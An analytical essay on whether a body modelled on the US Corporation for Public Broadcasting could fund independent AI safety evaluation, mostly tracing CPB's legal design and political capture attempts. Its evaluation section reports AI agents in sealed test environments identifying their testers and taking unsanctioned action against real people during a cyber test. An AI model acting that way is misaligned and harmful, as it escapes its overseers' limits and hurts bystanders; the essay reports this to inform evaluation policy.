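# Could a public corporation modelled on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting fund AI safety evaluation without political capture?

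## What CPB did, and what AI evaluation needs paid for

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was a private nonprofit corporation that distributed federal money to public radio and television stations in the United States. Congress created it through the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 and took back its funding in July 2025, after which its board voted to dissolve it. CPB was an arm's-length body, meaning that it spent public money but no minister, President or department ran it from day to day. In principle, a similar body could fund AI safety evaluation, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The companies that build the systems have a conflict of interest if they pay for this testing, and so does a government that favours some of those companies over others.

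### A funder that made no programmes

CPB made grants. It "never produced programming", according to its *About CPB*, and it did not own, operate or control any station. In the 2025 fiscal year it had 544 grantees, representing 1,216 radio stations and 365 television stations. Its main appropriation that year was $535 million, according to its funding history. Its spokesperson put its staff at roughly 100 in Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025).

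A formula in the law determined where most of CPB's money went. CPB could keep 5% for administration and had to spend 6% on "system support". The other 89% went as grants to stations and programme makers, three quarters of it for television and one quarter for radio, according to *Public Broadcasting* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. Most stations did not depend mainly on these grants. The 2026 edition puts CPB's station grants at about 10.6% of public television's revenue and 6.0% of public radio's in 2024, though the share was much higher at some rural stations.

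The part of this budget most relevant to AI evaluation is system support, which paid for things that every station used. *CPB's Federal Appropriation Request & Justification* lists music licences, staff training and shared computer systems among them. System support received 6% of the $535 million, or about $32 million. Congress voted a further $60 million in 2025 for the "interconnection", the network that carries national programmes to local stations. So perhaps 15% of CPB's federal money bought common equipment and services, and most went to individual stations and producers. A fund for AI evaluation would probably spend more on common equipment and services than on individual evaluators, since there are far fewer evaluators than stations and much of what they lack is the same.

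### What an AI safety evaluation is

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, builds evaluation suites, which are sets of tests that its staff run on the most powerful models to learn what they can do and how safe they are. The suites cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability of AI agents to act on their own, effects on society, and safeguards (measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests).

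A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) illustrates the work. It used a cyber range, which the institute defines as a simulated computer network that experts build so that a model can attempt a complete attack on it, starting from a first foothold. UK AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. Its newest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger defences and has no deliberately planted way in, so the model must find its own. Staff switched off the models' cyber safeguards because they wanted to know what the models could do, and the public versions might have refused. They then ran each model many times without human help.

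The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 a run.

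A success shows that the model can do at least this much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. In this case the conditions were favourable, because safeguards were missing and the set-up contained a misconfiguration. A failure shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or more computing power. In one study in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed the capability that the testers measured. An evaluator who cannot afford long runs will therefore tend to report that a model is less capable than it is.

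Outside examiners might do more than test models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for audits that also cover a company's information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. The argument about who should pay applies to these audits as well as to model tests.

### What evaluators need in common

Evaluation infrastructure is the equipment, people and permissions that many AI evaluators need and would otherwise each have to find alone. It has five main parts, some of which are much easier to buy than others.

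Test software is the easiest part to fund. An evaluator needs a program that sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools, records what it does and scores the result. UK AISI wrote one, Inspect, and released it for anyone to use in April 2024. It later released a library of dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for running AI agents in sealed-off environments and, in June 2026, parts of its wider research software. This is ordinary engineering, so a funder with a modest budget could commission more of it or pay for its upkeep.

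Keeping a benchmark useful is harder than paying for its creation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is worth little once developers have seen it, because the tasks can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or not, and the score then reflects memory as much as ability. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit criteria "protected against gaming". After experts have been paid to write the tasks, somebody must keep the tasks confidential and keep replacing them, because tests also become too easy as models improve. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

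Evaluators need secure computing, with enough processors to run large models for long periods and isolated environments for tests that ask a capable system to attack things. The isolation has not always worked. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Later in the year it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it described security changes it had made and others still to come. A funder can pay for both processors and isolation, but companies dominate the market. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece, puts the privately owned share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80%.

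Much the same is true of staff. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities cannot match. A public corporation with enough money could hire them, but an ordinary public pay scale may not allow the salaries required.

Money mostly cannot buy access to the models. An outsider can test a public product, but a serious evaluation may require access to the model before release, with its safeguards off, or with a view of its internal workings. Only the developer can grant that. Developers usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues report, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, receives both early access and computing credits from companies whose models it examines, according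 to Hatheway. A public fund could replace the credits, but early access would still depend on the company's consent. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that a company can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time. A secure testing facility would at least remove one legitimate reason for refusing access, but guaranteeing it would require legislation.

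### Why shared tools go short of money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Free test software closely fits this definition. Suppose a new tool costs $1 million to build and ten evaluators would each gain $200,000 from it. Somebody should build it, because together they would gain $2 million. But no single evaluator will spend $1 million to gain $200,000, and each has a reason to wait in case another goes first. In general, a tool is worth building when *n* × *v* exceeds *C*, where *n* is the number of users, *v* is what each gains and *C* is the cost, but a user acting alone will build it only when *v* exceeds *C*. Tools that meet only the first condition go unbuilt. Even more tools would be worth building if we also counted the gains to people who never run a test but rely on the results,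 such as insurers, customers and the general public.

This problem is severe for evaluation because nearly all the expense comes before the first result. UK AISI says that its first suites took "thousands of hours" to build. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, while a typical run costs $168, so another evaluator could borrow the finished range at almost no extra cost.

The argument has limits. Private money pays for some shared work, and Brundage and colleagues look to philanthropists and AI companies as well as governments to fund research on better auditing methods. The theory predicts too little private spending, but that could still be a lot. Secret benchmarks are also an imperfect fit, because their owner can exclude people and could charge for access. However, the obvious customers are the developers being tested, and an evaluator who depends on their fees has a conflict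 of interest. The argument supports collective funding, but it doesn't favour a public corporation over a grant programme inside a government department. The funding also needs to be steady, because tests that expire within months need constant replacement, though depending on one funder year after year gives that funder influence over the work.

### Capture, termination and insulation

Political capture here means that officeholders steer a body's appointments, grants or findings towards their own ends. For example, a President might have a fund suppress a damaging result about a friendly company. A legislature that tells the fund to put cyber-attacks ahead of privacy has not captured it, because setting priorities for public money is the legislature's job. Many real cases would fall between these two, and people would disagree about them along party lines.

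An episode Sexton describes gives some idea of the danger. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials, but no systematic evaluation had found the model riskier than its rivals. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Officials acted without an evaluator rather than influencing one. But Sexton raises the suspicion that the decision depended on a company's relations with the White House, and every verdict from a captured evaluator would raise the same suspicion.

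Industry capture means that the companies being evaluated steer the body that evaluates them. Sexton sees this risk in proposals for licensed private auditors, who could turn into "rubber stamps" because the laboratories they audit would pay them. Public funding addresses that risk but creates a risk of political capture. Brundage and colleagues rightly ask for auditors free of "commercial or political influence", but this leaves open who could pay for them on those terms.

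Termination, the abolition or complete defunding of a body, is distinct from capture. A captured body may survive for decades, and a government may close a body because it could not control it. CPB's directors treated the two as alternatives. CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) reports that they chose to dissolve the corporation on the ground that a "dormant and defunded" CPB might be politically manipulated.

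Insulation is the set of legal and financial features meant to keep politicians from controlling a body. CPB's role was "to shield stations from political influence", according to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's *About Public Media*. Its own insulation included fixed terms for directors and money that Congress voted two years ahead. It is much less obvious that such features also protect a body from termination. They might even make termination more likely, if politicians who cannot control a body decide they would rather end it.

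Politicians can control a public fund in three main ways. They can appoint and dismiss its directors. They can steer its output, which for a broadcasting fund means its grants and for an evaluation fund would also mean its choice of tests and the publication of results. They can also threaten its money. A threat may work without being carried out, through anticipatory compliance, in which the fund changes a decision to avoid a punishment that somebody has only hinted at. This is the hardest form of control for an outsider to detect, because the evidence is a missing grant or test. In 2025 the White House and Congress used all three methods against CPB within about four months.

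The first question is whether a legislature could charter a private nonprofit to buy software, secret tests, computing and staff time for independent evaluators with public money, while preventing officeholders from easily manipulating its appointments, grants or findings. The second is how likely such a body would be to survive a government that disliked it. CPB's founding law and 58-year history are the most direct evidence on both questions, but they are a single case, and one about programmes, where bias is largely a matter of opinion. Statistics on the survival of government agencies cover many more cases in much less detail. American court rulings establish what Congress may lawfully put outside a President's control. Other publicly backed bodies, some of which collect their own fees, allow a comparison of funding methods, and experiments on who pays auditors are relevant to industry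 capture. The government AI testing offices are the closest in subject matter, but they have the shortest record, since the oldest date only from 2023.

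## How the 1967 law tried to keep government out

CPB's design began with *Public Television* (1967), a report by the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television. The commission was a private group of 15 people set up by a foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It proposed that Congress charter a nonprofit, nongovernmental "Corporation for Public Television" and fund it with an excise tax on television sets. Manufacturers would pay 2% at first and never more than 5%, which would raise about $40 million in the first year and eventually $100 million a year. The money would go into a trust fund so that the corporation would not have to ask Congress for money every year.

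The commission also wanted to limit the President's influence over the board. Its witnesses explained the plan to a Senate subcommittee in hearings recorded by National Educational Television, which supplied programmes to the stations (*Senate Communications Subcommittee Hearings; 2*, 1967). The President would appoint six directors, who would elect six more. One witness argued that a President with only a few seats to fill would have to pick plainly competent people, and could more easily resist regions and interest groups that wanted a seat. He admitted that the first six would still be the President's creatures to some extent.

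Congress agreed to create the corporation and added radio to its remit, but dropped both safeguards. Under the *Public Broadcasting Act of 1967*, the President appointed all 15 directors with the Senate's consent, and Congress authorised $9 million from general funds for one year.

### What the designers were afraid of

One fear raised in the hearings was that the government would use the stations to spread propaganda. Representative Claude Pepper of Florida, who supported the bill, said members had received a deluge of letters against it, most calling it a Hitler-type "propaganda ministry", according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Senate Communications Subcommittee Hearings; 1*. House members repeatedly raised the danger that a party might manipulate a live national network, according to National Educational Radio's *House hearings on public broadcasting; Public Broadcasting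 Act of 1967, part two* (1967).

The other fear was that politicians would punish public television for programmes they disliked. One senator, apparently Hugh Scott of Pennsylvania, predicted that officials drawing up each budget would ask themselves whether they had enjoyed last year's programmes. They could hide their prejudices behind the budget, since a cut needs no stated reason. He said that he too would be "full of ideas about reprisal" the first time a programme attacked him.

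This second fear is probably more relevant to AI evaluation, where an unwelcome finding could provoke the same response. It is also the fear the commission's tax was meant to address.

### Why Congress left out the tax

James Killian, who chaired both the commission and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's board, told the senators that freedom from the yearly budget process mattered more than the tax itself. If Congress passed the tax but reviewed the proceeds every year, he said, the plan would have failed. He accepted the $9 million as a start, but thought permanent reliance on annual votes would "seriously compromise the independence" of the corporation.

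Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News who now advised the Ford Foundation, the largest private donor to educational television, went further. He thought even the "most distinguished and courageous board" could not protect news programmes from the appropriations process, and he wanted no federal money spent on news, not even from a dedicated tax. The foundation had proposed a communications satellite whose commercial users would pay for part of public television, and Friendly wanted that income to pay for news. He also foresaw that the tax would be dropped. Each way of raising money had its own opponents, and he warned that a "consensus of negatives" would eliminate them one by one until only general funds were left.

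The hearing supplies two explanations for the omission, one procedural and one political. Senator John Pastore, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed out that it had no authority over taxes, which must start in the House and pass through other committees. He said that writing a tax into the bill would do it "irreparable harm" and might look like a rebuke to President Johnson, who had asked for a year to work out long-term financing. The political explanation came from Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana, who sat on the Senate's tax-writing committee and saw nobody pushing hard enough for a new tax. He predicted that the next step would just be a larger appropriation, and asked whether it would be better to settle the financing now. McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president, replied that it was better to start. He was confident that agreement on a dedicated tax would follow, but said that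 the first step could not fulfil its promise without the second.

Hartke was right. The amendments listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* show that Congress authorised $20 million for CPB's second year of funding and $30 million for each of two later years, always from general funds. In 1975 Congress tied the authorised sum to what public broadcasters raised from other sources, up to a ceiling. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reported in *Public Broadcasting Financing Act of 1975* that the administration and an expert task force both considered this necessary to stop the budget process from intruding on free expression. Congress still had to appropriate the money, though it later did so two years ahead. In *A Public Trust* (1979), a second Carnegie commission proposed replacing CPB with a new trust, to little effect.

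It is hard to say how much difference the tax would have made. EBSCO's *Public Broadcasting Act of 1967*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the lack of a dedicated source of money among the constraints on public broadcasting's freedom of expression. Opponents of an annual appropriation can win by blocking a vote or reducing the amount, but they need a majority to repeal a tax, so a vague threat to next year's budget carries less weight. A tax should therefore help against capture, but much less against termination, because, as Killian told the senators, Congress could always repeal it. The majority that took back CPB's money in 2025 might have repealed the tax too.

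### A private corporation with a presidential board

Congress put CPB outside the government. Under the Act, the corporation "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government", and its directors do not become federal employees by serving on the board. In its report on the bill, the House committee called this arrangement "the most effective insulation from Government control", a passage the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump* (2025).

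Because CPB was a private corporation, no cabinet secretary supervised it. Its board hired its officers, who served at the board's pleasure, and the Act prohibited political tests in hiring and promotion. But Congress kept several powers over CPB. Killian had asked for an exemption from audits by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, but the Act allowed them in any year when CPB received federal money. The Act also expressly reserved the right to "repeal, alter, or amend" CPB's charter at any time. In 1978 Congress capped CPB salaries at the top rate for senior federal officials, so private status may not exempt a corporation from public pay limits.

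The President could influence the corporation by appointing its directors, and the Act limited that influence in two ways. No more than eight of the 15 directors could belong to the same party. Directors also served six-year terms, with five terms ending every second year, so a new President could not replace everyone at once.

Neither limit was very strong. A President could normally fill ten seats in four years if the Senate agreed, so staggered terms delayed a presidential majority without preventing it. The party limit still let one party hold eight of the 15 seats, enough to win any simple majority vote. The President also chose the directors from the other party, and that party's leaders had no formal part in the selection. He could therefore look for people who were sympathetic to him or simply easy to influence.

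The 1967 Act set out carefully how directors would be appointed but did not specify who may dismiss them. Later amendments added only a rule that a director who misses more than half of the board's meetings in a year forfeits the seat. The District Court wrote in 2025 that the law says "almost nothing about removal authority".

Congress later cut the board from 15 seats to nine. A 1981 law abolished five seats as of 1 March 1984, and a 1992 law abolished one more as of the end of January 1996. One party could hold at most five of the remaining nine. A majority of a full board fell from eight people to five, which made the board easier to control through a few appointments or dismissals.

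The rules on expired terms also changed. The original Act let directors stay until a successor had qualified. Under the current text, they must leave by the end of the calendar year in which their term expires. The board can therefore shrink if the President and Senate appoint nobody, and by April 2025 only five of the nine seats were occupied.

### The ban on federal direction

The Act's most direct clause on interference is now section 398 of title 47. An older law already barred federal officials from controlling educational broadcasting. The 1967 Act extended this ban to CPB, its grantees and contractors, and its charter and bylaws. No federal body or official may exercise "direction, supervision, or control" over any of these, except to enforce certain laws against discrimination. A companion clause protects the content and distribution of programmes.

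The White House would break this law if it ordered CPB to cancel a documentary, and so would a department that rewrote CPB's grant rules. Even if nobody ever sues, a clause like this gives a fund's managers a plain legal reason to refuse an instruction.

The law's ban on government control is much weaker against pressure that stops short of an instruction. An official who remarks that next year's budget looks doubtful has not obviously directed anyone to do anything. Because the ban is an ordinary statute, a later Congress can override it by passing another one. The President also has the power to appoint the board, which is itself a form of influence. In 2025, the courts had to consider whether dismissing a director counts as forbidden "control".

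The Act also required CPB to work in ways that gave stations "maximum freedom" from interference, but some people saw the limits of drafting at the time. At one hearing, a questioner asked how much further legislative wording could go. The witness trusted the hearing record to settle the meaning but conceded that the text alone could have been "construed either way", according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Senate hearings on public broadcasting; Educational television, part one*.

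### A funder without a transmitter

The 1967 Act prohibited CPB from owning or operating a station, network, interconnection system or production facility. The current text also prohibits it from producing programmes, scheduling them or sending them to the public, a rule Congress seems to have added when it rewrote this part of the law in 1978.

Congress wanted CPB to be of little use to a propagandist. Anyone who captured its board would still need a producer to make the programme and hundreds of separate stations to broadcast it. The president of WNDT, New York's educational station, told senators that he would have opposed a system with "one great eager hand on a single switch". The Senate committee insisted in its report that stations must be "absolutely free" to decide what to broadcast.

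This separation protects much better against propaganda than against suppression. A captured board could not put a programme on the air, but it could refuse to pay for one, and if no one else funded it, the public would not know what it had missed. An AI evaluation fund that ran no tests of its own would have the same weakness, because its board could refuse to fund a test that might embarrass a favoured company.

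### The formula that sends most money to stations

The Carnegie Commission had wanted the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to pay the stations' running costs and the corporation to pay for programmes. Senator Pastore thought this contradicted the rest of the plan, which was meant to keep government out, because a government department would be paying the stations' electricity bills and salaries. Another senator imagined the department giving $50 million to struggling stations while its own bills were before Congress, and the stations learning to speak well of it. Congress instead gave CPB the power to help with running costs.

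That made CPB's choices about which stations to fund a potential weapon, and at first the law did little to limit those choices. The 1967 Act contained no distribution formula. The closest it came was a rule that no station or project could receive more than $250,000 of the first year's money.

In 1975 Congress set the first formula, which required CPB to pass at least 40% of its appropriation to stations, rising to 50% once the appropriation reached $160 million. Congress also limited each station's grant to half of what the station had raised from non-federal sources so that, as the House committee explained, no station would depend mainly on federal money. A 1981 law replaced the minimum shares with a division of the whole budget, and later amendments produced the version in force when CPB closed.

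Current's *CPB budget allocation formula, 1981* (2010) gives the results for the 2009 fiscal year:

| Use | Amount | Share | Who chose the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to television stations | $200.25m | 49% | Set by formula |
| Grants to radio stations | $62.30m | 15% | Set by formula |
| Grants to radio stations for national programmes | $21.22m | 5% | Formula; the stations then chose the programmes |
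| National television programmes | $71.25m | 18% | CPB |
| National radio programmes | $6.98m | 2% | CPB |
| System support | $24.00m | 6% | CPB, within uses listed in the law |
| CPB's administration | $20.00m | 5% | CPB |

A formula gave stations 70% of the money. Every television station on the air was entitled to a basic grant, and CPB had to divide the rest of this money under general criteria that considered local needs and rewarded stations for raising money elsewhere. To punish one station, a director would have had to publicly change a criterion that applied to many others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *National Public Radio v. Trump* (2026), counted the formula among Congress's measures to give public media as much autonomy as possible. That seems a fair description of the formula's effect, although the court presented the formula as part of the 1967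 design.

The formula left about a fifth of the budget for CPB to spend on national programmes, the ones most likely to annoy politicians in Washington. The law gave these grants some protection by having panels of outside experts judge proposals on merit where practicable and, from 1993, by requiring CPB to make its reasons for each award available to the public. But CPB could still use its "prudent business judgement" to reject a proposal that a panel had recommended.

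The law left two other openings for political influence. CPB wrote and reviewed the eligibility criteria, within the broad aims set by the law. Congress could also attach conditions to the money. Over the years it required stations to hold open meetings, required most of them to set up community advisory boards and, from 1999, barred them from sharing donors' names with political parties. These conditions are mostly unobjectionable, but Congress could impose worse ones in the same way.

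A fixed formula also makes it hard to direct money according to merit or urgency, and it is fair only if the recipients are similar enough to compare. Hundreds of stations met that condition reasonably well, but a handful of AI evaluators, each doing different work, probably would not.

### Objectivity and balance

The last of the main clauses restricts broadcasters rather than officials. It authorises CPB to support high-quality programmes, "with strict adherence to objectivity and balance" on controversial subjects. The 1967 Act also prohibited educational stations from editorialising or supporting candidates. EBSCO traces these restrictions to legislators' fear of an "Orwellian" government network.

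The duty of balance makes sense as a response to that fear. If an administration captured CPB, the administration's opponents could cite the clause against one-sided programmes. The duty may also have been a concession worth making to win votes, given the letters that Pepper described.

However, an administration that wants to interfere can use the balance clause just as effectively. The 1967 Act did not define balance or specify who should judge it, so any politician who disliked a programme could accuse CPB of breaking its founding law. The accusation might be sincere and sometimes even correct, which makes it more useful as pressure. An evaluation fund would be less exposed to such accusations if its law required accurate and repeatable tests, since outsiders could rerun them, but they could still argue about which tests the fund chose to pay for.

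In 1992 Congress set out a procedure for meeting the general duty. CPB's board had to invite public comments on the balance of programmes, review national programming regularly and take whatever steps it found necessary when it awarded programme grants. From 1993 it also had to report on these efforts every January to the President, who would pass the report on to Congress, even though the Act had tried to keep both out of programming.

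## CPB under pressure, 1969 to 2024

Until 2025, CPB's design protected its funding better than it protected its board. Successive Congresses and administrations repeatedly tried to change CPB. The Congressional Research Service lists programme decisions, balance, the make-up of the board and the division of the budget among their targets. There were attempts to capture CPB through its board from 1971 to 1973 and again from 2003 to 2005. The fights in the early 1980s, in 1995 and from 2017 to 2020 were over how much money it got.

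### Nixon looks for a way in

CPB started with an appropriation of $5 million for fiscal year 1969, which grew to $35 million by 1972. In February 1970 Clay Whitehead, a member of President Nixon's staff who later ran the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy, asked colleagues for names to fill five seats on CPB's board. He wrote that the board was not very visible but could have "a big influence over the course of public broadcasting", according to *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1970* (1979), published online by Current, public broadcasting's trade paper.

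On 23 September 1971 Nixon read in his daily news summary that Sander Vanocur and Robert MacNeil, journalists whom his staff considered hostile, would present a weekly political programme on public television. He regarded this as the last straw. The same day an aide passed on his demand to end all funding for public broadcasting immediately, as Current's *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1971* recounts.

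Nixon could not get the cut he wanted that year. Whitehead's draft reply explained that CPB had received $30 million of the year's $35 million in August, and that the executive branch no longer legally controlled that money. The White House could ask Congress for less the following year, but the cut would affect *Sesame Street* and local stations in 223 congressional districts as well as Vanocur. Nixon's advisers concluded that abolishing CPB was politically impossible, and one reported a belief that Congress would "ram the money for CPB through over our protests".

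Since termination was not feasible, the White House tried to capture CPB. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy chief, advised taking over its management. By October 1971 Nixon had appointed eight of the 15 directors, but his staff considered only four or five of them reliable. Senators had insisted on some names in exchange for confirming others, and even friendly directors tended to think CPB was "a great thing". Senate confirmation and staggered terms were slowing Nixon down, and the next five seats would not come up until the spring of 1972.

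Meanwhile, Whitehead's office planted stories in the trade press accusing the two journalists of bias and encouraged speculation about their salaries. He also told a convention of educational broadcasters that they were becoming affiliates of a centralised network. The complaint had some substance, since many stations did resent CPB's dominance. But Whitehead wrote in a memo that the issue was valuable because it would let the administration pursue its aims "without appearing to be politically motivated".

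In December Nixon approved a bargain proposed by Tom Moore, one of his appointees to the CPB board. Moore promised that the board would withdraw from news and public affairs and remove CPB's president. In return, the administration would send Congress a two-year funding bill in mid-January, before CPB's president had left. Antonin Scalia, the telecommunications office's general counsel and later a Supreme Court justice, had recommended dropping the plan because he thought it would probably fail and then become public.

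### How far the board gave way

In January 1972 Representative William Springer told a CPB director that the corporation would get no appropriation of any kind if it kept funding networked news, news analysis and political commentary, according to Current's *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1972*. Later that month the board voted to stop funding them. It also cut its grant to the centre that employed Vanocur and MacNeil from $1.6 million to $1.2 million, which ended the centre's plans for full coverage of that year's party conventions.

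CPB had not yet lost any funding, so this looks like anticipatory compliance. Fear doesn't fully explain it, though, because some of the directors wanted the same result as the White House. The board also refused to go as far as Moore's wider ban on controversial public affairs programmes.

In June 1972 the House voted 254 to 69, and the Senate 82 to 1, to authorise $65 million for CPB for the next year and $90 million for the year after. Nixon vetoed the bill on 30 June. He argued publicly that CPB was becoming "the center of power" in a system built around local stations, and asked for $45 million for one year instead (House of Representatives, *Message from the President of the United States Vetoing H.R. 13918*, 1972). In a private memo four days earlier, Whitehead had also argued that a veto would reduce federal spending on politically controversial programmes and that tight budgets would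 help the board cut news. So Nixon used the veto to try to capture CPB rather than close it. CPB received only $35 million for 1973, the same as the year before.

The veto also drove out CPB's leaders. Its chairman told Whitehead that day that he would not stand again, and its president resigned in August, citing the direction of the industry and his health. The board replaced them with two people the White House had favoured. Thomas Curtis, a former congressman, became chairman, and Henry Loomis, a career official, became president. Whitehead's talking points for a meeting between Nixon and the two men began with "the necessity of dumping" the public affairs centre. In November Loomis sent Whitehead 276 pages of CPB's draft programme plans with a note saying that no one at CPB knew he had them. The 1967 law banned federal direction or control of CPB, but the ban offered little protection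 when CPB's own president cooperated voluntarily.

The takeover broke down in a dispute over scheduling. In the spring of 1973 CPB was negotiating with the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), the stations' own network organisation, over who would choose and schedule national programmes. Whitehead told Curtis that Nixon would probably veto the next funding bill if the board went ahead, and he and others telephoned directors one by one without telling Curtis. When the board then postponed the agreement, Curtis resigned. In a letter to Nixon, printed in Current's *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1973* (1979), he complained that these approaches had "seriously undermined" the board's independence.

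The directors elected James Killian to replace him. Killian had chaired the Carnegie Commission. On 31 May they approved an agreement under which PBS would draft the schedule, CPB and PBS would jointly monitor balance, and stations would receive a growing share of CPB's money. Nixon signed a two-year authorisation that August.

The White House never secured the board, but it got a good part of what it wanted from the programmes, so it is not obvious who won. Whitehead told Nixon in a draft memo that October that the board was still evenly divided after five years of effort, but that public affairs programming was "on the downswing". By then the American Civil Liberties Union had sued Whitehead and CPB over illegal interference. Whitehead expected little to come of the suit, but it led him to keep contacts with CPB to a minimum. The statutory ban may therefore have helped even without a ruling.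 Curtis's resignation probably helped more, because he was the administration's own choice and his accusation was hard to dismiss as partisan.

### A chairman who acted alone

Kenneth Tomlinson chaired CPB's board from October 2003 to September 2005, the position that Nixon's aides had struggled to fill. He believed that PBS's Friday night programmes leaned left, especially *NOW with Bill Moyers*. In 2005 two senior House Democrats asked CPB's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate what he had done in response.

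The CPB Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Actions Violating The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967* describes how Tomlinson hired a consultant to classify guests on *NOW* and three other programmes as conservative or liberal, and sometimes as pro-Bush or anti-Bush. The contract totalled $20,200, well below the $50,000 at which CPB required competition. Tomlinson signed it without the board's authorisation, and most directors learned of it from newspapers.

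He went further with *The Journal Editorial Report*, a programme built around the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion staff. While CPB and PBS were negotiating over it, he privately advised one of its creators on how to get his own show and what format to use. CPB then paid the full $4.1 million for the first season. In e-mails he told staff to threaten PBS's programme money if PBS did not balance its schedule, though the inspector general found no evidence that anyone delivered the threat.

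Tomlinson also consulted White House staff about CPB's next president. The board's majority-party members chose his candidate, Patricia Harrison, a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee. The inspector general found evidence suggesting that "political tests", which the law forbids in hiring, had been a major criterion in the search. Tomlinson rejected the findings as "malicious and irresponsible", according to Current's *Probe finds Tomlinson’s unilateral actions at CPB exceeded chair’s authority* (2005).

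Some of what the chairman did was lawful. The 1992 balance procedure required CPB to review national programmes, so he had good grounds for ordering a review of some kind. But CPB had never settled how to measure balance, which left him free to make up his own method. In 1986 it had abandoned an earlier attempt, partly because it had concluded from its own research that nobody knew how to measure balance properly.

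CPB's private status made this easier. Federal purchasing and personnel rules did not apply to it, so it depended on its own controls, which were weak. Executives who handled the consultant's contract assumed that the board had approved it. The contracts office asked about the approval, but nobody took the question to the chairman or the other directors.

The inspector general reported to the chairman, but the chairman could not block an investigation. Tomlinson resigned from the board on 3 November 2005, after hearing the preliminary findings and 12 days before the findings were published. The inspector general's evidence was limited because the White House did not let him interview its staff and he relied heavily on people's memories. He told Current that he had found no organised right-wing takeover, only a chairman who was looking for Republicans to fill jobs.

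Harrison kept her position with the board's unanimous support and still held it in 2023. During the first Trump administration, she publicly defended CPB's funding against a President of her own party, so a partisan appointment does not always produce a partisan executive.

Congress did not threaten CPB's budget to bring this about. The appropriation rose from $363 million for 2003 to $396 million for 2006. Steady funding does not prevent a chairman from using the money for his own plans.

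Both accounts rely on unusual evidence, namely memos that Nixon's staff never meant to release and internal e-mails that an investigator was able to read. A more discreet chairman could have rejected unwelcome proposals for years and left almost no evidence. The two known attempts in about 55 years are therefore a minimum, and we cannot estimate how many more there were from the history of one corporation.

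### Voting the money two years ahead

The Nixon administration itself revived the idea of long-term funding. In March 1974, Cole told the President that Whitehead wanted to offer five years of funding in exchange for guarantees of local control (Cole, *Funding of Corporation for Public Broadcasting*, 1974). Whitehead reasoned that the administration lacked the votes to end public broadcasting, and that another short-term funding bill would leave CPB's central power intact for a future liberal President.

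Gerald Ford took up the proposal in February 1975, asking Congress for a law that would appropriate five years of money at once, starting at $70 million for 1976 and rising to $100 million for 1980. The government would pay one dollar for every $2.50 that public broadcasters raised elsewhere. Ford (1975), in *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Continue Federal Funding*, argued that it would be irresponsible not to check how the money was spent, but that strict accountability could turn into government direction of programmes. Five-year funding would allow periodic rather than yearly review.

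Congress normally spends in two steps. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and a separate appropriation provides the money. Ford wanted both in one law, but the House Appropriations Committee, whose power rests on the second step, refused. It was "not persuaded" that CPB's budget problems differed enough from those of other publicly supported bodies. Congress therefore passed a five-year authorisation without money, and the committee instead offered an advance appropriation, which Congress votes one or more years before the year the money is to be spent. CPB later described this as a bipartisan compromise that would protect programmes from politically motivated interference.

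Ford's own telecommunications office objected that yearly votes on advance funding would insulate CPB no better than ordinary yearly votes, according to *H.R. 6461*, the White House file on the bill (Cannon, 1975).

In March 2025 Congress passed its appropriations act for fiscal year 2025, which, the Congressional Research Service notes, included $535 million for CPB for fiscal year 2027, beginning on 1 October 2026. The money for 2026 was already in law from the year before. A member of Congress who was angry about a programme that spring could therefore use the next ordinary budget to cut only the money for 2028, by which time the programme might be over and the member might have lost an election.

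Ford's advisers were right that Congress would still vote every year, but the delay put time between a funding cut and whatever had provoked it, and CPB and its stations could use that time to prepare. Opponents also could no longer stop money already promised just by blocking a vote. They needed both houses to pass a rescission, a new law cancelling money that had been appropriated but not yet spent.

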